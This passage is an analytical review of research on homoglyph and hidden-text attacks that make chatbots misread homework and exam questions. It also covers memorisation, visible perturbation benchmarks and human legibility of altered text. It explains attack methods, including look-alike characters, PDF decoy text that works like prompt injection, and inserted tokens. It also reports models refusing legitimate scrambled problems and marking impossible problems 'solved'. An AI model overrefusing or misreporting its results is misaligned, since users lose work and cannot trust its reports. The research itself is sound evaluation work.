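| 6. 5-gallon jug into 3-gallon jug | 1, 4, 3 | 0, 3, 3 |

Starting with 8 gallons, no jug holds 4 until the sixth pour. A student who made all six pours with a 6-gallon jug would reach 4 gallons on the third, keep pouring, and finish with 3 gallons in each of the smaller jugs.

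The verdict is "yes" for both sizes, so this example has the same weakness as the one with 7x. A look-alike of 5 would have avoided it, because with only 5 gallons of water each jug always holds 0, 2, 3 or 5 gallons, and measuring 4 is impossible. A model that assumed an 8-gallon jug would then get both the verdict and the proof wrong.

#### A misread number

Another exercise is to find a formula for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ. Each term halves the remaining distance to 1, so the sum is 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

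The researchers first replaced the 1 at the top of all four fractions with a look-alike of 7. ChatGPT read the character as π, factored it out and solved the rest as usual, which gives π(1 − 1/2ⁿ). The right answer to the displayed question is 7(1 − 1/2ⁿ). A student who noticed the π could correct the answer just by changing it to a 7.

The researchers then replaced only the first 1, so that a person sees 7/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ. Since 7/2 is 3 + 1/2, the sum is

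3 + (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = 3 + (1 − 1/2ⁿ) = 4 − 1/2ⁿ

This time ChatGPT read the character as a 1 and solved the textbook series. Its answer is 3 too small for every n, and a student could not fix it by swapping one symbol for another.

Altering one character therefore did more damage than altering four. When all four were the same, ChatGPT didn't need to know their value, because it could take any common factor outside the brackets. When only one was altered, the ordinary 1s around it suggested that it was a 1 too. This explanation is convincing for this exercise, but the researchers report only one answer to each version, and ChatGPT might not read the look-alike the same way every time.

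### Memory or a good guess?

Alexander and colleagues attribute these errors to the textbook questions in the models' training data. Some models have memorised mathematics questions, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed by cutting questions off partway and letting the models continue. One question began "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B instead wrote a question about divisors.

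The researchers then gave a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. It completed 54.6% of the questions exactly and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the questions and answered only 2% correctly, so it had evidently memorised many of the MATH-500 problems.

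Restoring a single deleted word is much weaker evidence of memory. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) ran the same kind of test on seven open models with 60 recent contest problems, half of them newer than any of the models. No model completed a problem exactly when given the first 60% of it. When given 80%, the models completed it exactly in 8.6% of cases, and in 6.2% for the newest problems, which they can't have memorised. Contest problems often end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which is easy to guess.

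These results support the 60% test that Wu and colleagues used, but the question without "rational" still has 16 of its 17 words. A model that has learned the theorem could restore the missing word without having seen the exercise. It could also have treated the omission as a mistake by the person asking.

The 8 in the jug puzzle looks more like memory, although a model could also have guessed it from the other two jugs, since 5 + 3 = 8. The grammar exercise fits the memory explanation less well. If ChatGPT had recalled the textbook version, it should have restored the 2 and written a rule with two 1s. It may have left out the character it couldn't identify, or defaulted to 0ⁿ1ⁿ, the standard example in courses on grammars.

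Giving the models the first 60% of each homework question and asking them to complete it would show whether they have memorised the questions. Another test would be to try the attack on new exercises of the same type, where look-alike characters should fool the models less often if memory causes the errors. Alexander and colleagues report neither test.

### The results

The researchers collected 164 questions from 12 homework assignments, many of them taken from Kenneth Rosen's textbook *Discrete Mathematics and Its Applications*. They excluded every question with a picture or diagram, which left 69. They report that they could alter all the questions successfully, with these figures:

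| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per question, mean | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Attempts per question, range | 1 to 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Characters changed per attempt, mean | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| Characters changed per attempt, range | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

The perfect success rate means little by itself, because the researchers could keep trying until the model failed. A model that gets a question wrong 10% of the time for reasons unrelated to look-alikes would have a 72% chance of failing at least once in 12 attempts.

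The mean number of attempts is more informative. If every question ended in one success, about 65% of attempts worked on ChatGPT (1 ÷ 1.54) and about 60% on Gemini. Occasional mistakes can't explain rates that high, though the rates apply only to look-alikes that passed the test in step 3.

The minimum number of changed characters is 0 for each chatbot, and the researchers don't explain why. The zeros mean that they recorded at least one attempt per chatbot without any homoglyphs. If such an attempt counted as a success, the model got the question wrong in ordinary characters, and homoglyphs didn't cause the error.

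They also write that changing a single character was enough in most of their experiments. Because the mean was about three characters, this can be true only if the remaining attempts averaged more than five.

The chart captions for these results give 164 questions, but the main text describes an experiment on 69. The captions are probably wrong. If they are correct, the results include questions whose pictures the chatbots never received, and a wrong answer to one of those would prove nothing about look-alikes.

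In the paper's abstract and conclusion, Alexander and colleagues claim to fool all modern language models, but they tried Anthropic's Claude on only a few questions and give no figures for it. Claude requires an account, and they worried that a saved prompt history would make the method less effective. This suggests that they used ChatGPT and Gemini without signing in. They don't name the versions of either, and a student with a paid subscription may have a stronger model than the ones they tested.

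They don't list the code points of their look-alikes either, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. They also give no rule for marking answers, so it is unclear whether a correct verdict with a proof of the wrong statement, as in the jug puzzle, always counted as a success.

### What an ordinary 6 would have done

The method changes two things at once: the question itself and the characters that encode it. To separate their effects, a tester needs all four combinations:

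| | Ordinary characters | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook question | The chatbots answer correctly | The chatbots usually answer correctly |
| Changed question | Not reported | The chatbots answer a different question |

The missing combination is the control required by the definition of a tokenisation-level attack. The only result that fits it is for the question without "rational", where the models answered a different question even though every character was ordinary.

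Other researchers have found many such failures in ordinary text. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed a condition in each of 158 simple Chinese problems. In one of them, two cars set off in opposite directions instead of towards each other, and the question is still when they will meet. The models' scores fell by 52 points on average, and OpenAI's o1 fell from 86 to 30.

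The models may have mistaken the changes for typing errors, so the researchers also told them that the problems were correct and to follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on the changed problems to 41, but the average loss was still 47 points. The models' attempts to correct supposed errors therefore seem to explain only a small part of the loss.

Classic puzzles produce similar results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) altered the numbers or conditions in 25 of them to make 149 variants. The best models were almost perfect on the originals, but OpenAI's o3 solved 60% of the variants and GPT-4o solved 30%. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was told outright that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the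 Tower of Hanoi.

Newer models still have this weakness to varying degrees. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on real riddles and on questions that look like riddles but have a literal answer. All nine chose the right kind of reasoning less often on the imitations than on the real riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro used literal reasoning on the large majority of the imitations, while every other model still looked for a clever answer to more than a third of them.

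Models might therefore have answered some of the 69 homework questions wrongly even without look-alikes. Yet Yan and colleagues did not allow changes that only swapped one number for another, because models handle those well. A capable chatbot would probably have noticed an ordinary 6 in the jug puzzle. The answers to the series exercise are better evidence that the look-alikes mattered, since a model is very unlikely to read four ordinary 7s as π. The study shows that look-alikes can cause misreadings, but it can't show how many of the 69 questions were misread because of them.

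### Answers that come with a warning

When only one character in the series was altered, ChatGPT began by saying that a couple of the symbols hadn't displayed properly. It then called the series a standard one and solved it with a 1. It still answered a different question, so this meets the second condition for an attack. But a student who reads the first line knows something is wrong and can retype the number.

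More recent models may do this often. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, took 30 mechanics problems and made an impossible version of each by changing one value or assumption, using ordinary characters. The models had to end every reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". They were also given the valid versions, so the researchers could check whether each model could solve the original problem.

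Three of Anthropic's recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received between them. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". Three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 30 of their impossible problems.

Yang and Wang tested impossible problems, not problems made illegible to a model by look-alike characters. Their results still show that a marker who checks only the final answer will miss warnings elsewhere in the response. Alexander and colleagues don't report how many of the chatbots' answers to the 69 questions included a warning.

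### Claims about readers and about the model

Alexander and colleagues say that people won't notice the altered characters, but they report no test with readers. They also say that the characters disrupt tokenisation and corrupt the model's internal representations, without having measured either effect. The claim that tokenisation skips characters is doubtful for the look-alike that ChatGPT read as π, because ChatGPT put a symbol in the right place all four times.

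With an open model, a tester could run three versions of the jug puzzle, with an ordinary 6, an ordinary 8 and the look-alike of 6, and compare the hidden states at that position and at the words that follow. If the states for the look-alike move closer to those for the ordinary 8 from layer to layer, the model is filling in the textbook's number as it reads. If they stay apart from those for both ordinary digits, the model may not arrive at 8 until it starts to write its answer.

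## How these attacks differ from attacks on meaning

A model can answer the wrong question even when every character in it is ordinary, as the chatbots did when Alexander and colleagues deleted the word "rational". To tell that kind of failure from a tokenisation-level attack, it helps to alter one question in several ways:

> 6 people sit at a round table, and you pick 3 of them at random. What is the probability that the 3 sit in consecutive seats?

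There are 20 ways to pick 3 people out of 6. In 6 of them the three are neighbours, with one group starting at each seat, so the answer is 6/20, or 3/10. The question is adapted from one in MATH, a dataset of American high-school competition problems. The original has ten people, and its answer is 1/12.

### One question, four alterations

| Alteration | What a person reads | What the model receives | Right answer | Where an error would arise |
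|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph: Cyrillic б in place of the 6 | 6 people | bytes 208 and 177 instead of the digit's 54 | 3/10 | in identifying the number |
| Paraphrase: "How likely is it that 3 people picked at random from 6 at a round table are side by side?" | the new wording | the new wording | 3/10 | in understanding the wording |
| Irrelevant sentence: "2 of the people wear glasses." | the question and the extra sentence | the question and the extra sentence | 3/10 | in deciding which facts matter |
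| Visible change: 7 in place of the 6 | 7 people | 7 people | 1/5 | in solving the new problem, or in overlooking that it is new |

With the last three alterations, the person and the model read the same words, so a wrong answer means the model has misunderstood those words or reasoned badly about them. With the homoglyph, the person sees a 6 where the model receives б. A capable model may well recognise the б as a 6, in which case the substitution causes no error. But a model that can't identify it may assume the familiar ten people and answer 1/12, which is the correct answer to that different question.

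Only the visible change alters the right answer. A tester who changes the 6 to a 7 must also change the answer key, or a model that correctly answers 1/5 will be marked wrong.

### Who can notice the change and what repairs it

Anyone who compares the altered question with the original will see the paraphrase, the extra sentence about glasses and the 7. Without the original, only the extra sentence looks out of place. The homoglyph is hard to see even side by side, but a program that lists code points will immediately find a Cyrillic letter in an English sentence. It will find nothing unusual in the other three versions, which contain only ordinary characters.

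The repairs differ in the same way. Someone can restore the question by replacing б with 6, without understanding probability. To remove the irrelevant sentence, they have to work out that glasses don't affect where people sit. A paraphrase needs no repair, since it is a valid question that the model should be able to answer.

The two kinds of attack also expose different weaknesses. A model that answers 1/12 to the version with б may be very good at probability, and its error is evidence only about how it handles odd characters. A lower score on a test full of homoglyphs is therefore not evidence of weaker reasoning. A model that fails on the version with glasses has trouble ignoring an irrelevant fact, and cleaning the text won't help.

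### The retyping test

A tester can usually tell the two classes apart by retyping the displayed question by hand in ordinary characters and giving it to the same model in a new conversation. If the error goes away, the encoding caused it. If it stays, the cause is probably the meaning or difficulty of the question. The tester needs to try both versions several times.

Typing the question out matters because copying and pasting it would keep the hidden characters. Formulas also need care, since typing 2ⁿ as 2n changes the question and could cause a new error.

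The test also misses trap words. A careful typist who sees "movestable" will type "movestable", and the tokeniser will split it in the wrong place again. The Chinese examples are already in ordinary form, so retyping them changes nothing. An error that remains after retyping can therefore still come from the tokeniser. To rule that out, the tester has to mark the true word boundary or control the split.

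#### When both causes contribute

Suppose a tester asks the round-table question 20 times in each of three forms, with these invented results:

| Version | Wrong answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Ten people, ordinary characters | 0 |
| Six people, ordinary 6 | 4 |
| Six people, look-alike б | 15 |

The model can solve this type of problem, but with an ordinary 6 it still fails four times, perhaps because it sometimes answers the familiar question about ten people. The look-alike raises the errors to 15, and retyping brings them back to 4. The encoding therefore accounts for about 11 of the 15 errors.

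Familiarity may still have contributed to the 11 errors. If most of the wrong answers were 1/12, the look-alike hid the number and the model filled it in from the well-known problem. The same look-alike might do less harm in a question that has no well-known version, because the model would have no obvious number to substitute and might reply with a question about the symbol. Retyping shows that an error would not have happened without the odd character, but other causes may have been necessary too.

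### Typos and scrambled text

Typos don't fit clearly into either class. If the question asks for the "probabilty", a person sees the mistake but reads the intended word, while the model receives different tokens. This resembles a tokenisation-level attack, except that the change is visible and the person and the model are given the same letters. The retyping test doesn't settle which class a typo belongs to, because the result may depend on whether the typist copies the error or corrects it without thinking. Some typos produce another real word, such as "there" for "three", and can mislead people too.

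Other classifications avoid the difficulty by dividing attacks differently. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, put typos, look-alike characters and synonyms in a single class, since all replace one piece of text with another. They treat keeping the meaning and looking unsuspicious as separate requirements that an attack may or may not meet. In their example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in "Save me it's over 100°F" made a translation system write 22°C in German. The new sentence looks unsuspicious but has a different meaning. A look-alike character can meet both requirements, and a typo usually keeps the meaning and looks like an honest mistake.

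Scrambled text is another intermediate case. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, alternating the letters of two problems, or writing the text back and forth across a grid. They told the model how to undo 12 of the 13 changes. A person with pen and paper could recover the problem exactly, but many of the rewrites break words into single letters, which changes the tokens completely.

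GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer questions, not because it misread them. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters classified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model.

The grids give some evidence that the tokens matter. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran along the rows, which left most words whole or backwards. It solved 65% when the text ran up and down the columns, which put neighbouring letters on different lines. Qwen3's score fell from 16% to about 1%. Golikov and colleagues blame broken tokens for failures of this kind in the open models. But reading columns also takes more work than reading rows, and they counted any answer over the length limit as wrong, so the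 tokens may explain only part of the difference.

Retyping the question works well as a test for hidden characters, but for visible damage a tester also has to try the undamaged text. Retyping the grid exactly would change nothing, which would seem to point to meaning or difficulty as the cause, even though the mathematics and wording of the underlying problem are the same as before.

Golikov and colleagues also had to avoid accidentally corrupting the encoding. Reversing a formula can produce a backslash followed by b, which software may interpret as a backspace, so they inserted spaces after backslashes.

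### Tests with visible changes

#### Small edits to competition problems

In tests of meaning, the altered question is fully visible and the researchers know its right answer. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two versions of each of 279 problems, chosen from the hardest in the MATH dataset. The simple version changes something inessential, usually a number, so the original method still works. The hard version has a similarly small edit that makes that method fail. Both edits change the answer, so a model can't score by repeating the original answer. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits, and a second person checked each answer.

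The researchers tested 18 models without letting them run code. These are the shares of right answers for five of them:

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

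The simple changes lowered the two strongest models' scores only a little. The hard changes lowered every model's score, but they also make the problems harder, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model relied on memory. The 16.49-point drop reported in the abstract for o1-mini is the gap between the simple and hard versions. Its drop from the original problems to the hard versions is 15.8 points.

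#### New names and new settings

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, separated changes of wording from changes of substance. Their dataset, PutnamGAP, contains all 1,051 problems set in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, between 1938 and 2024. Each has five altered versions:

- Four of them only rename the variables. In a problem about the shape of a buoy, the radius r becomes "radius", an unrelated noun ("monument"), a misleading name ("perimeterlength") or a meaningless string ("qzxwvtnp"). The answer stays the same.
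- The fifth changes the setting but keeps the plan of the proof. The buoy's two cones become one shorter cone, and the answer changes.

In the main test of 18 models, o3 solved 51.5% of the originals, 46.8% of the versions with meaningless names and 38.6% of those in a new setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 78.4%, 72.9% and 63.5%. Hao and colleagues report a median loss of 10.3 points for new settings and 2.1 for renames. Their model-by-model results give slightly different medians, about 12 points for new settings and between 1 and 3 for the four kinds of rename, but new settings still cause the larger loss.

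Some of the loss comes from problems becoming harder in the new setting. The researchers had a DeepSeek model compare each original with its new version, without seeing how the tested models had done. It judged 487 of the new versions harder, 27 easier and 537 about equal. On the 537, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. The largest average loss from a rename on the same problems was 2.0 points. Most of the overall loss therefore disappears when the comparison is limited to versions judged about equally hard, although 17 of the 18 models still did worse in the new setting.

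The renames also give a rough idea of how much broken tokens matter in visible text. A string such as "qzxwvtnp" should need more tokens than "monument", but the median loss across the 18 models was about 3 points for both kinds of name, so splitting a name into more pieces seems to have added little to the loss. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 11.8 points on the meaningless strings and 4.7 on the unrelated nouns, but those results come from a sample of only 100 problems, and not all of its answers were usable. In the new settings, the model's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9%.

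In another experiment, when a model solved the original problem but failed on an altered version, the researchers gave it the beginning of a correct solution. This helped significantly with renamed problems, though 55 to 60% of those failures remained. It made no significant difference in the new settings. Restoring a hidden character is much easier than repairing either kind of failure.

#### Paraphrases and irrelevant sentences

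In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) compared several kinds of visible change by turning 100 school arithmetic problems into 4,473 tests, at up to five levels of severity, and giving them to four models. The stronger models handled paraphrases, misspellings and layout changes well. GPT-4o-mini did badly when the problem contained irrelevant sentences or padding, but Gemini 2.5 Flash handled both without trouble. All four models, including o4-mini, did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions.

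Irrelevant text has caused much larger losses in accuracy. Golsefid cites a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which adding one clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%.

An edit designed for one problem can also lower accuracy far more than a routine paraphrase. In an example from *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts rewrote a competition problem using their knowledge of its conventions and unstated assumptions. The answer stayed the same, but the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70% to 20%. The organisers presented this as an example of a weakness, so the average effect of such edits is probably smaller.

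### Right answers with wrong reasoning

An altered question can also spoil a model's reasoning while leaving its answer correct. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, looked for such cases in five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model gave its answer first and then explained it. The researchers inserted about one token into the question for every five in the original, using the model's internal calculations to find tokens that would disturb the explanation but not the answer.

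Among questions the models had originally answered correctly, the share that got a right answer with wrong reasoning after the attack ranged from 3.7% for Qwen2.5-7B to 13.7% for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three sets of questions. Wrong answers were much more common, at 30 to 50% of cases depending on the model.

Human annotators compared 50 altered questions from each set with the originals and judged that the meaning was preserved in 98% of the single-step arithmetic problems, 94% of the multi-step ones and 88% of the common-sense questions. But a person can understand a question and still see that something is wrong with it. One altered problem says that a man bought "4 preferred8 doughnuts", where the original had 48. Readers would notice this change, although Jiang and colleagues call their changes imperceptible.

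It isn't a clear example of an attack on meaning either. The inserted word breaks up a number, and a model might reasonably read 4 or 8. In another problem, three children have 16 balloons between them. The altered text contains the fragment "amps-bal", and a DeepSeek model took it for a fourth child with two balloons of its own. Its explanation gave a total of 18, so its addition was correct but it had misread the question. A second version of the attack adjusts the embeddings directly instead of changing the text, which someone who can only edit a question can't do.

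The success rates of 4 to 14% are also uncertain and could be far off, because GPT-3.5 judged whether each explanation was wrong, and human annotators agreed with it only about 80% of the time. On multi-step problems with Llama-3-8B, random tokens produced the effect in 10.0% of cases and the full method in 14.7%, so choosing the tokens carefully added fairly little.

### The familiar question under both kinds of attack

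Some of the errors that Huang and colleagues found make the division between the two classes look less sharp. In their hard version of the round-table problem, ten people sit at the table and three of them give talks in a specific order. The first speaker must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. This requires the three to sit together, which has a probability of 1/12, and the second speaker to be in the middle, which then has a probability of 1/3, so the answer is 1/36.

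Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied the condition that the three had to sit together but left out their order, and answered 1/12. It was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and about 3 of its 10 mistakes were of this kind. In another problem, o1-mini had to find the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, whereas the original problem was to find all of them. In 5 of 20 attempts it gave both 10 and 13, although the answer was just 10.

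These errors are very similar to Gemini's answer about an 8-gallon jug. In each case the model solved the familiar problem instead of the one written, but only the jug puzzle contained a disguised character. So besides causing faulty reasoning about the question asked, a semantic-level attack can make a model reason well about a different question, even though the model received every word.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that a habit carried over from familiar problems caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude's, though these figures are rough because the sample was so small. When they put the original problem and its solution into the prompt as an example, the large commercial models solved many hard versions they had failed before, but failed many they had previously solved. For most models, the net gain was under 5%.

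A wrong answer alone doesn't show which kind of attack produced it, but anyone can still tell the two kinds apart by inspecting the question's code points and retyping it. Claude could read the words about the order of the speakers, and it used them correctly in half of its attempts. A model that can't identify a look-alike character can only infer what it stands for from the rest of the question.

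The model may also recognise a look-alike 6 and still disregard it in favour of the textbook's 8, just as Claude disregarded the order of the speakers. To help tell this apart from a misreading, a tester can ask the model to copy out the question in ordinary characters before solving it. If the model writes 8, it probably misread the character, but if it writes 6 and then solves the puzzle for 8, the encoding didn't mislead it. Copying may itself improve the answer, so the tester should also record how often the model goes wrong without it.

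## Readability for people and use in exams

Researchers often say that people can't see their changes to a text, which may mean that the altered text looks identical to the original, that people can still read it correctly, or that nobody notices anything odd. Text that looks identical usually meets all three criteria, but other altered text may meet only one. For example, people can read a sentence with an accent on every letter, but they will notice the accents. Conversely, a reader may mistake an altered 3 for an 8, notice nothing odd and solve the wrong problem.

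### Can people read it correctly?

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, asked six university employees and students with native or near-native English to restore sentences in which a program had replaced 20% to 80% of the characters. In the easiest version, the program only added an accent above or below a letter. In the harder versions, it chose characters whose official Unicode names refer to the same letter, or characters that looked similar as images. The readers restored 60 to 120 sentences of each kind.

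Even with 80% of the characters altered, readers got at least 93% of the characters right on average. Accents made almost no difference. Readers restored 75% of the accented sentences perfectly and copied 72.5% of the unaltered ones without a mistake.

An error rate of 7% does little harm in a news sentence but could ruin an exam question. At that rate, a homework question of average length from the study by Alexander and colleagues would have about 12 wrong characters, and one wrong digit is enough to ruin it. Eger and colleagues found numbers especially hard to restore. In one of their altered sentences, 3,000 workers looked like 3,080 and 4,320 cars looked like 4,370, and a reader could not tell from the rest of the sentence which numbers were right.

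Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of accents in *When Vision Fails*, paying 200 people to take an online survey and keeping 194 responses. Respondents read short sentences with stray accents and retyped them in ordinary letters. Depending on the sentence, between 93.3% and 97.9% of them typed it correctly. Most mistakes were similar words, such as "tube" for "tub". The paper doesn't report how often people miscopy the same sentences without accents, so the accents may not have caused all the mistakes. Adding up to five such accents lowered a question-answering model's score from 67.6 to 5.0.

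More varied look-alikes can make a word unreadable. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, replaced letters with similar shapes from over 100 writing systems. They showed 150 online workers two altered versions of a word, without the original or a sentence around it, and asked which was more legible, or whether both or neither were legible. About a third of the test words with a clear verdict were illegible. The researchers looked for borderline cases, so typical look-alikes may be easier to read.

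A teacher can't judge legibility by counting the changes. Seth and colleagues tried to predict it from the number of letters replaced and how far the new characters were from the originals, but the prediction agreed with their own judgement only 56.7% of the time. The workers only had to say that a word was legible, so some may have read it as a different word.

A single misread letter can change the right answer. Nguyen and Chen (2023), in *FiRo*, give the example of "Tom testified against John" and "Tom refused to turn on his friend". These statements contradict each other, but would not if the second were about Tim. They also report that experts disagree about how much damage readers can tolerate. Some studies found that scrambled inner letters and mixed capitals do no harm, while others found that they sometimes stop people from understanding a text.

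### Do people notice it?

People in a reading test know that the text is damaged. Thao, Sawaya and colleagues (2019), in *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, instead asked 2,067 internet users in Japan whether 18 web addresses were safe, and why. Three of the addresses imitated Amazon, Google and PayPal with characters that looked exactly like the ordinary letters. Nobody gave a valid reason for distrusting these three, while four people gave one for an imitation of Booking.com with a very slightly different g.

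Seven other imitations had visible differences, such as an accent or a misspelling, but only 8% to 23% of people gave a valid reason for distrusting each one. The best-recognised was "faeceb0ok.com".

Between 31% and 63% of people called each of the four near-perfect imitations unsafe, but between 68% and 94% also called each of the seven genuine addresses unsafe. People were suspicious of everything, so their reasons are essential for judging whether they detected the imitations. The researchers left out vague reasons, such as a feeling that something was wrong, though some of the people who gave them may have seen a difference they couldn't describe.

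Students read exam questions more slowly than web addresses but have less reason to suspect a trick. The results therefore suggest that exact look-alike characters will also go unnoticed in exams, and that many students may miss a visible accent on a letter.

### Fonts, copying and screen readers

These tests measured reading by eye, and even then, how closely a look-alike resembles the original character depends on the font. If the font lacks the look-alike, the device takes it from another font, where it may be taller or bolder, or displays an empty box. A look-alike that is perfect in a teacher's word processor can stand out on a student's phone, or when a student with dyslexia switches to a font that is easier to read.

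Teachers rely on students copying the question to get the altered characters into a chatbot, but students also copy text to translate a question, look up a word or paste a file name into a program. A dictionary search may fail if the word contains a Cyrillic letter. If a student pastes "data.txt" with a Cyrillic а, the program will not find a file whose name is all Latin letters.

The problem is most serious for students who use a screen reader, a program that turns text into speech or braille. It reads the underlying characters rather than their shapes, so it receives the same input as the model. Depending on the program and its settings, it may mispronounce a word that contains a look-alike, spell the word out, announce a foreign letter or skip the character. If it skips the 6 in the jug puzzle, a blind student can't solve it, even if the 6 looks perfect on screen.

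A partial search found no tests of altered questions with people who use screen readers, so we don't know how often this would happen. In these studies, "readable" means readable by people who can see the page.

### Programming assignments

Salim and colleagues tested altered assignments on students as well as on models. They gave five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GitHub Copilot, Python assignments from the first two computer science courses at the University of Arizona. No model fully solved any problem from the first course. Copilot did best on short problems from the second course, averaging 51.5%.

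The researchers then altered the assignments in ten ways, some in the wording and others in the characters. For the student study, they chose six assignments on which at least one alteration had worked very well against GPT-3.5. Where an alteration removed text, they replaced it with a picture of that text, so the page looked almost the same. When a student copied the words into ChatGPT, the picture was not copied with them.

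The researchers recruited 30 undergraduates who had already passed both courses, paid them $20 each and told them to solve three assignments with ChatGPT within a week. They excluded one student who had used GPT-4. They later asked the students whether they had noticed anything unusual. The average score on the unaltered assignments was 71%. The table shows how much of the score each alteration removed.

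| Alteration | Cases in which the student noticed | Score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes throughout the text | 14 of 16 | 31% |
| Look-alikes in a few words | 9 of 13 | 18% |
| File and function names replaced with random words | 7 of 11 | 16% |
| Sentences removed | 6 of 10 | 10% |
| Characters removed | 7 of 12 | 7% |
| Words removed | 5 of 7 | 0% |
| Sentences rephrased | 1 of 3 | 0% |

Salim and colleagues report a combined reduction of 77%, but they chose the most effective alteration for each assignment after seeing the results, whereas a teacher has to choose beforehand. The average reduction over all 72 altered cases was about 15%. Each combination of assignment and alteration had only a few students, so the best result for an assignment may also be partly due to chance.

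The students noticed the alteration in 49 of the 72 cases. The look-alikes included accented letters such as à and ý, so this result is weak evidence of how often students would notice exact copies such as a Cyrillic а. The average loss was 15% whether or not students noticed. When only a few words contained look-alikes, the loss was 44% for the four students who missed them and 7% for the nine who noticed, but these groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

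In 32 of the 49 cases, the students who noticed something expected ChatGPT to handle it, and they lost only 9% on average. Those who rewrote the wrong or missing parts of the solution lost nothing. Students who edited the assignment text lost the most, 31%, perhaps because they had received the most heavily altered versions.

Alexander and colleagues cite earlier research on programming problems as evidence that students do the work themselves when AI tools fail. Their own study gives this idea little support. Participants were told to use ChatGPT, so the study can't show what they would have chosen to do, and most of those who noticed a problem let the chatbot deal with it.

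### Exams with hidden text

Two systems from Arizona State University, both published in January 2026, alter the document instead of the characters on the page. *Integrity Shield* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for PDF exams. The same team's *DOPE* (2026) also covers web pages.

A PDF contains the shapes to draw and a separate table of the characters they stand for. A person sees the shapes, but a program that extracts the text uses the table. If someone edits the table so that the shape 6 stands for the character 8, the page still shows "6-gallon jug", but the extracted question contains an ordinary 8. The two systems can also add invisible text in white or transparent letters, or cover a different question with a picture of the real one.

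All this happens before tokenisation. The tokeniser correctly splits the ordinary characters it receives, but they spell out the wrong question. The effect on the reader and the model is the same as in a successful homoglyph attack. A more capable model has no advantage if it works only from the extracted text, because nothing in that text looks damaged.

DoPE uses a language model to write the hidden question, or decoy. For a multiple-choice item, it keeps the options and rewrites the question so that one of the wrong options becomes right. For a true-or-false item, it writes a statement with the opposite answer, and for a long-answer item, it changes one phrase. A student who copies a language model's answers will make a predictable set of mistakes, which a second program looks for.

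| | Integrity Shield | DoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 10 or 30 | 1,826 |
| Models | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Exams with no usable answers, by model | 92% to 94% | 94% to 100% |
| Answers that followed the decoy | 91% to 93% of questions | 91.4% of AI-assisted submissions flagged |

The models' accuracy on the Integrity Shield exams fell from 94–97% to 3–8%. These effects are much larger than any in the student study by Salim and colleagues, but here researchers, not students, uploaded whole exams to the models. DoPE's protection is weaker if a student copies only the visible text.

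#### Refusals and wrong answers

When a model gives no usable answers to an exam, it may have refused the task or produced gibberish. The DoPE paper acknowledges using techniques similar to prompt injection, in which hidden text gives a model instructions. Answers that follow the decoy are misreadings, unlike refusals and gibberish.

The two results for Integrity Shield are hard to reconcile. If over 90% of the exams produced no usable answers, the models can't also have followed the decoy on over 90% of all questions. The researchers write that the models follow the decoy whenever they attempt an answer, which suggests that the second figure covers only the exams that the system failed to block, which would be two or three of the 30.

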